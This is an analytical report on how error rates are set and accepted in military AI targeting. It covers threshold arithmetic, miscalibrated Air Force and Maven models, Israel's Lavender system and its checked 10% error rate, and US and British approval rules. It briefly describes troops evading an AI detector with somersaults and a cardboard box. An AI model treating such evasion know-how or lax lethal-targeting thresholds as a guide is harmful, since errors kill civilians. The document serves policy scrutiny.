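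| Cost of a false positive, cost of a false negative | Probability needed to flag | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 | Flag nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 1 | 90% | 1,622 | 415 | 111 | **100** |
| 1, 1 | 50% | 182 | 55 | **39** | 100 |
| 1, 9 | 10% | 198 | **135** | 279 | 900 |
| 1, 20 | 4.8% | **220** | 245 | 609 | 2,000 |

Each of the three thresholds is the best choice under some pair of error weights. With weights of 9 and 1, switching the model off is better than using any of the three, though a threshold above 0.9 might do better still. The model and the test images are the same in every row. An engineer can fill in the table, but somebody else has to choose the row, because how many missed launchers would be as bad as one mistaken strike is a policy decision that no dataset can settle.

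The harm from errors also depends on where the military is fighting. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of Maven, said in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that people in the programme had told her a miss at sea hits water while a miss in a city hits civilians, and that the US would probably accept more risk at sea. In the rule, F is lower at sea. This reasoning is sound if civilian ships have left the area, but somebody has to check that they have.

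F and N also depend on what happens after a match. If a flag only leads an analyst to spend an hour on a phone's records, F might be 1 and N might be 20, so a phone with a 19% chance of belonging to a courier is well worth the hour. If the flag leads to a strike, 19% is far too low under any values of F and N that a government would defend in public. A threshold set for the first purpose therefore should not carry over to the second. The NSA's slides give every false alarm rate at a 50% miss rate, which is convenient for comparing methods, but they contain no argument that missing half the couriers was the right trade-off.

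Law can also limit the choice. Additional Protocol I requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but it attaches no percentage to "doubt". The Pentagon's law of war manual used to reject any such legal presumption, Just Security reported, because the presumption might demand more certainty than war allows. In 2023 the Pentagon revised the manual to tell commanders to presume civilian status unless the available information indicates otherwise. Both versions were in effect positions on how large F should be.

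The rule treats every false positive as equally bad, when ten wrongful strikes on one village may do more harm than ten in different places. It also ignores the limits on analysts' time, which often determine the threshold in practice, because a team that can check 500 phones a month will check the top 500 whatever the formula recommends. Any threshold, including one that an engineer chose by default, implies a ratio between the harm of a false positive and the harm of a missed target, so people who object to putting a value on a civilian's life don't avoid that judgement by leaving the ratio unstated.

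### When a score is not a probability

The rule needs a probability, so a model's score can be used in it only if the model is calibrated, which means, for example, that about 90% of the items it scores at 0.9 are real matches.

The agency's launcher model fails this test. Of the 56 images scoring between 0.5 and 0.9, only 20 (36%) show launchers. Of those scoring between 0.3 and 0.5, about 6% do. If a missed launcher counts nine times as much as a false alarm, an engineer who took the scores at face value would set the threshold at 0.1. But a threshold of 0.5 clearly gives a lower weighted total of errors than 0.3, and going below 0.3 would probably only add more empty images.

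Developers can correct this by comparing scores with outcomes on labelled images and rescaling them, but the correction holds only for the base rate in those images. Suppose one test image in ten shows a launcher, and the model gives an image a corrected score of 0.9. The odds of a launcher were 1 to 9 before the image was scored and 9 to 1 afterwards, so the evidence multiplied them by 81. Across the province, where one image in 10,000 shows a launcher, the same evidence raises the odds from 1 to 9,999 to 81 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.8%. An analyst who reads the 0.9 on the screen as the probability of a launcher will overestimate it more than a hundredfold.

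Calibration can also fail because the images have changed. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported an example that the US Air Force described in December 2021, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Radar Sweep* (2021) picked it up on 13 December. An experimental program had worked well when its sensor viewed one surface-to-surface missile at a slant. Testers then gave it data from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, said the program was then accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its confidence was 90%.

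An operator who trusted that 90%, and acted whenever a match seemed more likely than not, would have acted on these outputs and been wrong about three times in four. Simpson was right to worry more about the overconfidence than the low accuracy. If the scores had dropped to 0.25 along with the accuracy, the operator would have had a warning. Simpson blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should give up on recognising targets with AI.

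This well-known result also rests on limited evidence. It comes from an official's remarks about one experimental program, and Defense One reports neither the number of images nor what "accurate" meant. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so readers can't tell from the report which change caused the drop in accuracy. The result is almost five years old and shouldn't be used to measure current systems, though the mechanism behind it still exists.

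### New terrain, weather and deception

In training, a model learns to use whatever features distinguish examples with one label from examples with another. If every missile launcher in the training images stands on sand, a sandy background becomes part of how the model identifies a launcher. Testers who draw their images from the same collection will not notice this, because the launchers in their test images also stand on sand.

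*Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, reports that Maven models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The models also struggled in Ukraine with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Manson said that the US team gathered more satellite images and had contractors retrain the algorithms overnight, using the long column of tanks that was heading for Kyiv. Soon they were finding things. Poor results in a new place can therefore improve if there are fresh images, people to label them and enough time before anyone relies on the output. This would be much harder for a force looking for three rare launchers, because it would not have the many examples that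 the column outside Kyiv supplied at once.

Weather and equipment cause problems even where the terrain is familiar. When the military tried Maven's algorithms on drone boats to track ships, sea spray on the lens sometimes made them lose track of a ship, Manson told Hendrix. In the early trials in Somalia, the software assessed each video frame separately, so its detections flickered on and off and distracted the analysts. A test on clean still images would not have revealed either problem.

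An enemy also has reason to make a system perform worse than it did in tests. Lawfare describes a trial by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which eight Marines tried to get past a system trained to detect Marines. Some somersaulted and others hid under a cardboard box, and the system failed to detect them, though a person watching would have noticed the box. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged. He considers it better suited to big offensives, where troops are in the open.

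Deception is harder to allow for than snow, because the enemy can change it in response to the model. If testers measure 90% recall in June and the enemy learns in July how the model recognizes targets, the June figure may be useless by August. Testers won't be able to tell from the model's output, because a sudden fall in detections could mean either that the enemy has left or that he is using better camouflage nets.

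### Maven and human analysts

The most widely quoted figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Military Times' account of the data, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. The human analysts worked with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, according to *Maven, a System That Analyzes Satellite Data to Identify Targets*.

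People clearly did better on that task. But a rate of "correct identification" could mean recall, precision or the share of objects that got the right name, and each would matter differently to a commander. (The 10% error rate that journalists have reported for Israel's Lavender system is ambiguous in the same way.) A recall of 60% would mean that Maven missed four objects in ten, while a precision of 60% would mean that four in ten of its flags were wrong. Neither figure would measure the other kind of error. Military Times also gives no human rate for bad weather, when people presumably do worse too.

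The comparison also did not measure how well people and software perform together, which is how the military uses Maven, and the two may make different mistakes. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) recounts from Manson's book that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong, and that special operators at first disconnected the software. But during a live raid, Maven detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. A detector that is usually wrong can still be worth having if a false alarm takes only a glance at the screen to check and a miss could get a soldier killed.

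The 2024 figures may be out of date, since NGA may have replaced or retrained those models. The Pentagon and NGA do not seem to have published a newer accuracy rate. NGA's website claims "high accuracy" for Maven without giving a number. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that NGA has created formal evaluation criteria and a standard model card, a short document that describes a model and its performance. It also reports that NGA has accredited two models, one of them within Maven. This suggests that NGA has measured accuracy, but the article gives no results. The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No-Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence* gives a figure for latency instead, which had improved by 80% in a year. Faster detections are useful, but they may be no more accurate. Kraus notes that Maven's budget is classified and that the project has for years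 been exempt from reporters' freedom of information requests.

Newer Air Force trials don't fill the gap, because they tested a different task. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* covers software that proposes plans of attack, some of which were unusable. Proposing a bad plan is a different kind of error from misidentifying a truck, so a success rate for planning is no evidence of how accurately software identifies targets.

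Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards, according to Manson's account in GZERO Media (2026). At a constant error rate of 1%, a figure invented for illustration, daily errors would have risen from 10 to 50. To keep errors at 10 a day, the military would have had to cut the error rate to 0.2% or find enough people to catch the other 40.

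## How did Israel's Lavender system get its labels and its accepted error rate?

The Israeli military used a program called Lavender in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, in which militants killed about 1,200 people and abducted 240. Abraham (2024) revealed the program in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. (The AI Incident Database reproduces most of the text.) His sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who said they had worked first-hand with AI that generated targets for assassination. Four of them said Lavender had marked some 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, about one in 62 of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. The military disputes much of this, including that it has a system that makes such predictions.

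Lavender marks people, while another system, Habsora or "the Gospel", marks buildings and other sites. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said analysts used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and the machine produced 100 a day. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) notes that these figures count proposed targets, not airstrikes. The military credits the Gospel with reducing civilian casualties, but critics cited in OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) call it unproven at best.

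### The training records

According to Abraham's sources, Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Developers trained it on records of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It then searched surveillance data on the rest of the population for people with similar characteristics. Three people familiar with the military's systems gave a similar account to the Washington Post for a December 2024 investigation, which the NZ Herald republished. They said a person's score could rise if he was in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed his address or phone number, or appeared in Hamas files.

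A source who had worked with the data science team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. Its training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants, and civil defence workers. He feared that the model would therefore mark other civilians whose communications looked similar. For example, if civil defence workers call hospitals and ambulance stations at all hours, a model trained to treat them as militants may also give a high score to a paramedic with no connection to Hamas.

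Only one person made this claim about the training data, but other sources described mistakes that fit it. They said Lavender sometimes flagged police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people with the same name and nickname as an operative, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one. Better labels would not have prevented the last two kinds of mistake, which come from linking a record to the wrong person.

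The war probably also made some of Lavender's warning signs less useful. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* notes that people in a devastated territory may borrow a relative's phone or move repeatedly to survive. If Lavender learned from peacetime data that frequent moves suggest militancy, its scores for displaced civilians would have risen as the bombing went on. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, though it lacked full access to Lavender's inputs.

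### A wider definition and a lower threshold

Abraham's sources said that before the war, the army used the term "human target" for a senior operative whom it could kill at home even if civilians were nearby. An officer had to cross-check the evidence on each one. After 7 October the army extended the term to every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever his rank. Commanders could have made that decision without software, but Israel had not routinely tracked junior members, and officers could not investigate tens of thousands of them one by one.

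Even the wider policy did not settle who counted as a member. One source asked whether the term covered someone who helped Hamas without a salary, or someone who had left. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said that the army at times defined an operative more broadly, and that the machine then produced "all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers". He thought it was a shame to waste bombs on them, because they did not really endanger soldiers.

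B. also said that on days without enough high-scoring targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that superiors were shouting at his team to bring more. The total of 37,000 was a peak, and it changed with the threshold. B. seems to conflate the definition, which is what the score is supposed to measure, with the threshold, which is how strong the evidence must be. In this case, broadening the definition and lowering the threshold would have had similar effects, because a lower threshold lets in more people who only partly resemble the training examples, and those examples reportedly included civil defence workers.

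Under the cost rule in the previous section, a shortage of targets does not justify lowering a threshold, because it changes neither the harm of missing a militant nor the harm of a mistaken strike. The pressure for more targets came from the top of the government, according to an account in Yedioth Ahronoth retold in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026). About 48 hours into the war, the chief of staff told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, and when he heard that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets, he replied that he didn't care about targets. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets. That total includes buildings and other sites, so it does not show how many people the air force attacked because of a Lavender score.

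### The 10% error rate

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. According to Abraham's sources, they found Lavender was 90% accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas, and the army then let officers adopt the system's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. Ynetnews gives the same sequence in its summary of a Guardian report, but this isn't independent confirmation because the Guardian quotes the same testimony.

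Because the staff drew their sample from people whom Lavender had already selected, the 90% is most naturally a precision, not a recall. The exact sample size is not public, so take 400 as an illustration. If 40 of the 400 were errors, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 400) ≈ 0.03,

or about three percentage points either way. Ten per cent of 37,000 is 3,700 people, and the margin gives a range of roughly 2,600 to 4,800. These are people wrongly marked. The number wrongly attacked could be much lower, since the sources do not say how many of the 37,000 the air force tried to kill.

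The margin covers only chance variation in who was sampled. The result also depends on the threshold in force when the staff took the sample. Suppose Lavender had marked 20,000 people by then, with 10% errors, and officers later lowered the threshold and added 17,000 more, with 30% errors. The full list would contain 2,000 + 5,100 = 7,100 errors, or 19%, even though the check had been sound. The 30% is invented, but lowering a threshold usually raises the error rate among the people marked.

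The staff's definition is a more serious problem. Abraham reports that they checked for affiliation with Hamas, but he also writes that 10% of those marked were not members of its military wing "at all". An employee of a Hamas-run ministry is affiliated with Hamas but may have nothing to do with its military wing. If 60 of the 360 "correct" people in the illustrative sample were such employees, a checker who counted only members of the military wing would find 300 correct matches and 100 errors. The error rate would be 25%, or 9,250 people out of 37,000. If the checkers shared the developers' loose definition, they would mark all 60 as correct, and neither a larger sample nor more careful staff would reveal the problem.

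B. said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a marked man had given his phone to his son, his older brother or someone else. If the checkers asked only whether the phone's registered owner belonged to Hamas, they would also have counted these cases as correct, even though the air force might then bomb the house of whoever was carrying the phone.

### Twenty seconds

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each person and dealt with dozens a day. He checked only that the target was a man, which he could often tell from a voice. The army assumed that the military wings had no women, so it treated any woman on the list as a mistake. This check would catch the error if an operative had given his phone to his wife, but not if he had given it to his brother or if the system had mislabelled a male civil defence worker.

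A rough calculation suggests that the size of Lavender's list did not by itself force anyone to approve targets in 20 seconds. At that speed, one officer could get through 37,000 people in about 206 hours. The Post's sources said that vetting recommendations from Lavender and the Gospel took longer, from three minutes to five hours, and that about 300 soldiers staffed the military's target centre around the clock early in the war. If all 300 had worked only on Lavender's list, they could have spent half an hour on each person and finished in about eight days, working eight hours a day. The calculation is only a rough guide because they had other targets to vet and intelligence goes out of date.

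The Post's account of the rules is more varied than B.'s. Two people said the military had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without any corroboration. Another person said that at certain times the only check was that the target was male. A former official said senior commanders could not tell from their daily reports whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source.

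Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, conclude from the Post's investigation that the early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. Their claim about commanders is better supported than their claim about the early reports. The longer vetting times reported by the Post show that 20 seconds was not universal, but its source's description of the male-only check is consistent with B.'s account of some approvals.

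An officer who checks only a target's sex because a commander ordered it is obeying, not necessarily showing automation bias. *AI for Military Support* (Schneier 2026) even describes an experiment that found Israeli personnel averse to algorithmic advice. But trust in the software did influence the rule, since B. said his team dropped its fuller checks after finding that Lavender was right most of the time. If anyone trusted Lavender too much, it may have been mainly the people who wrote the rule.

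B. defended the method, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That concern is reasonable, but to act on it the army would have needed to know how often human analysts made mistakes in the same weeks, and neither Abraham nor the Post reports such a figure. Another officer argued that a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time. But under the cost rule, the army should require stronger evidence against a supposed junior militant than against a supposed commander, because missing a junior militant does less harm, while killing a civilian by mistake is just as bad in either case.

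### Civilian deaths per target

Commanders decided how many civilians their forces could kill along with a target separately from the Lavender score, which contains no information about who else is in the house. Two of Abraham's sources said the limit for a junior operative was 15 or 20 in the first weeks of the war, whereas the army had previously allowed no civilian deaths when assassinating low-ranking militants. B. said the limit fell from 15 to five after a week and later rose again. The army on several occasions authorised killing more than 100 civilians to assassinate a battalion or brigade commander.

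More sources report these limits than report the 20-second approvals. The Post cites Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimony, for a limit of about 15 civilians per low-level member, and the New York Times for a limit of 20. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the military, told the Post that in 2014 the accepted ratio was one civilian for a high-level militant.

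The limits on civilian deaths may also have mattered more than the model's errors. Suppose ten strikes each kill the marked man and 15 civilians. If the model is wrong about one of the ten men, the strikes kill nine operatives and 151 civilians. A perfect model would have reduced the civilian deaths to 150, while a limit of five with the same model would have reduced them to 51. The example may overstate the effect of the limits, because actual deaths per strike may have been well below them. It also doesn't account for the fact that the 16 people killed in a mistaken strike die for no military gain.

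Other people's decisions also raised the death toll. Abraham's sources said the army preferred to attack junior suspects at home, usually at night, because they were easier to find there, and used cheap unguided bombs to save the precise ones. Software called "Where's Daddy?" alerted officers when a target came home. One officer said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the pace of attacks had dropped. At a 10% error rate, about 120 of them would have been wrongly marked.

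The limits depended on estimates of how many people were inside a building. A soldier told the Post that his unit had to make these estimates for about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. He said it used phones connected to a nearby cell tower to infer how many people were still in a district, then divided that by the number who normally lived there. A building showed green at 25% occupancy or less, and a commander could then consider bombing it. The formula missed people whose phones were switched off and children who had no phone.

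### The military's reply and later evidence

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian in 2024 that it had no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict who is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said it was not a list of confirmed operatives the IDF could attack. The IDF said that its directives, in line with the law, require analysts to verify each target independently, and that commanders assess expected civilian harm for each target instead of by category. It rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

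Part of this reply is compatible with the officers' testimony, because the IDF describes what its directives require rather than what people did. The IDF's denial of any prediction is much harder to reconcile with the other evidence. In footage Abraham obtained of a 2023 lecture, the head of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said his team ranked the results and set the threshold. He also said that people made the final decisions, which supports the IDF's account of human control. The Post's sources later described the scores in similar terms and called the program Lavender.

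The documentary *NAZA*, by Abraham and Rachel Szor, brought new testimony in September 2026. Its title comes from the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage. News' *Oscar-winning directors NAZA reveals secret Israeli military systems behind Gaza killings* (2026) reports that the film draws on 24 anonymous insiders. They describe AI systems that identified large numbers of suspected low-ranking Hamas members, whom the military then bombed at home at night. They also describe the destruction of neighbourhoods where the military estimated that up to 25% of residents remained, the same figure the Post's soldier gave.

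The film's 24 interviewees should not be counted as 24 new witnesses to Lavender. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* points out that they speak about different subjects, and criticises the film for omitting independent verification and giving the IDF no chance to reply before release. Abraham also reported the original story, so some of the interviewees may have been sources for it too. The Guardian, which produced the film, answered that its team had interviewed more than 100 sources over three years and used leaked classified documents, according to Arab News' *‘NAZA’ team spoke to more than 100 sources for film*.

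The Jewish Chronicle's *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* objects that most of the witnesses were intelligence officers, who prepare assessments and do not make the final decision to strike. The Guardian says some took part in final authorisation. The objection gives some reason to doubt claims about who ordered a strike and why, but less reason to doubt claims about Lavender's labels and threshold, which intelligence officers would know about.

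In *netzpolitik.org*'s *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis which found that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. The factual basis for any such finding is still incomplete. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the military used its AI tools more for speed than accuracy, but cautions that outsiders can't fully verify the reports without access to the systems. Outsiders could examine the 10% figure without the software if they had the several hundred checked cases and the instructions given to the checkers. These would show whether a civil defence worker counted as a correct match.

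## Who may accept an error rate?

Someone in the Israeli army decided that Lavender was accurate enough for officers to adopt its lists. In the US military, several people would share such a decision, because putting a system into service, using it in an operation and acting on one of its outputs are separate steps.

### Three approvals

The official who approves a system for service can use test results. At a threshold of 0.5, the invented agency's launcher model finds 90% of launchers and wrongly flags 5% of empty images. A commander who is considering the model for an operation needs to know how many errors to expect there. In the province from the earlier example, with 100 launchers in a million images, the same rates give 90 correct matches and about 50,000 false alarms. An officer with one match on the screen must judge whether that image shows a launcher, using whatever else the staff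 know about the site.

| Approval | Who usually gives it in the US military | What that person accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Field the system | Acquisition officials, and senior Pentagon officials for many autonomous weapons | Average performance in tests |
| Use it in an operation | A commander, within the rules of engagement | The errors to expect in this place, at this threshold |
| Act on one output | The officer with authority to order the strike, raid or search | The chance that this match is wrong |

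These approvals are easy to confuse. The Israeli check of Lavender gave evidence about its list as a whole, which could support a decision to use the system but could not replace reviewing the evidence on each person. An approval can also cover less than people assume. The authorising official who lets Maven run on military networks mainly judges whether the software is secure, and may know little about how often it mistakes a bus for a launcher.

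### Directive 3000.09 and decision support

*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that under Directive 3000.09, many weapons that choose their own targets need senior Pentagon approval twice, before formal development and again before deployment. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must give the first approval. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The Deputy Secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need. Since the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, the department must notify Congress of a waiver in writing within 30 days, including its reasons and how long the waiver will last, so Congress may learn of a waiver only after the weapon is in use.

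The reviewers check, among other things, that the weapon has demonstrated "appropriate performance" and reliability under realistic conditions, according to a Department of Defense summary. They also check that its design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving that phrase undefined when it revised the directive. Basumallik and colleagues cite a congressional researcher, Kelley Sayler, who takes it to mean that humans must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but need not control it manually. On that reading, a commander could satisfy the directive by assessing an area and releasing a weapon that then picks its own targets there.

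Some autonomous weapons do not need the senior review. DefenseScoop reported in 2023 that the exemptions include weapons that defend bases and vehicles under an operator's supervision, and those that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. Cyber weapons are also exempt, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which describes the directive before its 2023 revision.

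The launcher model would not go to these reviewers because it releases no weapon and a person picks each target from its list. The missile that a commander then orders would not need the senior review either, because it is at most semi-autonomous.

This argument is probably right about the text, but the result is odd. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as cueing potential targets to an operator and ranking them, so its rules on design and testing apply to target-finding software inside a weapon. They do not apply when the same software runs on a computer at headquarters, where it might supply targets to every weapon in the theatre. The argument also depends on what it means for a person to select a target. An officer who approves a recommended target every 20 seconds has arguably selected each one, because the directive sets no minimum for time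 or evidence.

A practical argument for the exclusion is that three of the department's most senior officials could not carefully examine its hundreds of AI uses. A lighter review by less senior people would avoid that problem, at least for software that recommends targets.

### Tests, strategy and the missing number

The directive sets no numerical limit on error. Numbers are more likely to appear in a programme's requirements, which might state that a sensor must detect 90% of vehicles at five kilometres. The military service that wants the system usually writes these minimum values, and testers compare their results with them. An officer in a requirements office may therefore accept an error rate years before any commander sees the software. Outsiders rarely see the figure. Software programmes can also take a faster route that replaces the usual requirements document with a shorter statement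 of needs, which may contain no error rate.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's independent chief tester, reports on whether major systems are effective and suitable for combat. The administration's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, as Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

The Pentagon has set a general numerical limit on at least one kind of weapon error. In 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered that after 2018 US forces use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded. The department dropped the deadline in 2017 because it did not have enough safer replacements. A limit of this kind is therefore possible, but the department that sets it can also abandon it. (Unexploded bomblets are also much easier to define than wrongly labelled militants.)

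Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 emphasizes speed and sets no limit on error. KJZZ quotes its aim of an "'AI-first' warfighting force across all components". Basumallik and colleagues quote a passage in which Hegseth tells the department to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", roughly a model that does not quite do what people want. An official who delays approval for another month of tests now has to defend the delay, while one who fields the system early can point to the strategy. That may be the right policy for software that sorts maintenance records, but for software that ranks people as targets, it gives the official a reason to accept a model whose error rate nobody has measured in the field.

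The White House's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, also seems to set no numerical limit. It gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their procurement so they can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. The Pentagon has had six tenets for responsible AI since 2021, which focus mainly on oversight, verification and monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review of AI projects, told KJZZ that the tenets are only a memo, without the force of a department instruction.

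Section 1533 of the 2026 act requires a Pentagon team to write a standard framework for assessing AI models, including performance standards and testing procedures. Basumallik and colleagues point out that Congress set no performance thresholds. The framework is due in June 2027, and the department has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. By then, several generations of models will probably have been replaced. A system counts as "major" only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. Maven easily qualifies, but a tool that 20 people in a targeting cell use to rank suspects would not, although its errors could do far more harm than those of a popular tool for drafting emails. Basumallik and colleagues want Congress to ask how the department will assess systems with fewer users.

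### Verification, precautions and doubt

An officer deciding on an attack also has duties under the law of armed conflict, and no earlier approval can discharge them. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian, and take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. They must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States is not a party to the Protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

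When Britain ratified Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions in 1998, it said that "feasible" meant practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, including military ones. An officer with an hour to spare and a drone overhead might therefore have to take another look at a suspected launcher before striking it, while an officer whose troops are already under fire from the site might not. Acting on a model's match alone would rarely amount to doing everything feasible if the officer could easily consult a second source.

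Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 52 creates a similar presumption for places that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. States have narrowed the rule in their interpretations. Britain declared that the rule for persons applies only where "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed the available information, and that it does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. The Pentagon's manual also allows the available information to rebut the presumption.

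A classifier with only two categories removes the information this rule depends on. At a threshold of 0.5, a man who scores 0.51 and a man who scores 0.99 both appear on screen as "militant". An officer who sees only that word cannot tell which man the rule of doubt should protect. Designers could show the score and its measured accuracy, or add a category for uncertain cases, but none of the US rules described above specifically requires either.

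### Should the law give a percentage?

None of these articles states how probable it must be that a target is military, and international judges have not set a threshold either. In the 2003 Galić case, on the siege of Sarajevo, a trial chamber asked whether the attacker could reasonably have believed, given the information available, that the person was a combatant. The Obama administration's 2013 policy for strikes outside areas of active hostilities required "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilians would die. Two officers could still disagree about whether 95% satisfies that demanding standard.

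The lawyers Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss argue in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019) that the certainty an attacker needs should depend on what is at stake. The cost rule described earlier implies the same. A fixed percentage would have to apply both to a patrol under fire and to a strike that a staff has planned for a month. It would also be easy to manipulate, because an army that needed to reach 95% could widen its definition of a militant.

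But a rule about doubt in the individual case barely covers the choice of an acceptable error rate, which is a serious objection to judging each strike separately. If every one of the 13,000 strikes that the Pentagon's AI chief counted in Iran had rested on a 99% probability that the target was correct (a figure invented for the example), about 130 would have hit the wrong target. No single decision would look careless, but the officer who chose the 99% would have accepted those 130 mistakes in advance.

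In 2000, an expert committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia on NATO's bombing campaign reasoned that if precautions have worked in a very high percentage of cases, failure in a small number does not necessarily make them inadequate. The advice is not binding, and "very high" is hardly more precise than "feasible". But the committee treated the record of the whole process as relevant to whether the precautions were lawful, and an army can assess that record only if it counts its mistakes.

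It therefore seems sensible to leave the percentage out of the treaty, but leaving it out of the approval of a particular system is much harder to defend. An official who approves the launcher model for one province knows what counts as a launcher, roughly how rare launchers are and what will happen after a match. The official could set a maximum error rate in writing and withdraw approval if field checks find a higher one. The reasons for flexibility in the treaty do not apply to the approval, and a commander could still demand stronger evidence for any strike.

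### Britain and the international texts

Britain has gone further than the United States in applying one policy to both weapons and decision support. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936), published by the Ministry of Defence in November 2024, covers the development, testing and use of military AI generally, so it would apply to a British launcher model even though the model does not fire weapons. It also requires the main defence organisations to appoint Responsible AI Senior Officers, which makes it easier to find out who should have asked about a system's errors. For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, the ministry's 2022 policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement", which is about as flexible as the American phrase.

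JSP 936 does not seem to set a general limit on error either. In 2001, however, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, suggested that a yearly risk of death above one in 1,000 would be intolerable for most workers, and above one in 10,000 for members of the public. The comparison is imperfect, since war differs from ordinary work and nobody records mistaken strikes as well as workplace deaths. Still, it suggests that a government can state a tolerable risk of death without claiming that every death below the limit is acceptable.

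The main international text on automation bias is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, including Britain. It is not legally binding. The endorsing states agree that people who use or approve military AI should have enough training to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. Including the people who approve systems is useful because an official can trust a vendor's test results too much, just as an analyst can trust a match too much. The states also agree to test military AI rigorously for well-defined uses, but they set no pass mark.

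In the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, states have proposed similar measures against automation bias. The General Assembly affirmed in December 2024 that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle. This confirms the duties to verify and take precautions but adds no limit on error.

### May a supplier refuse a use?

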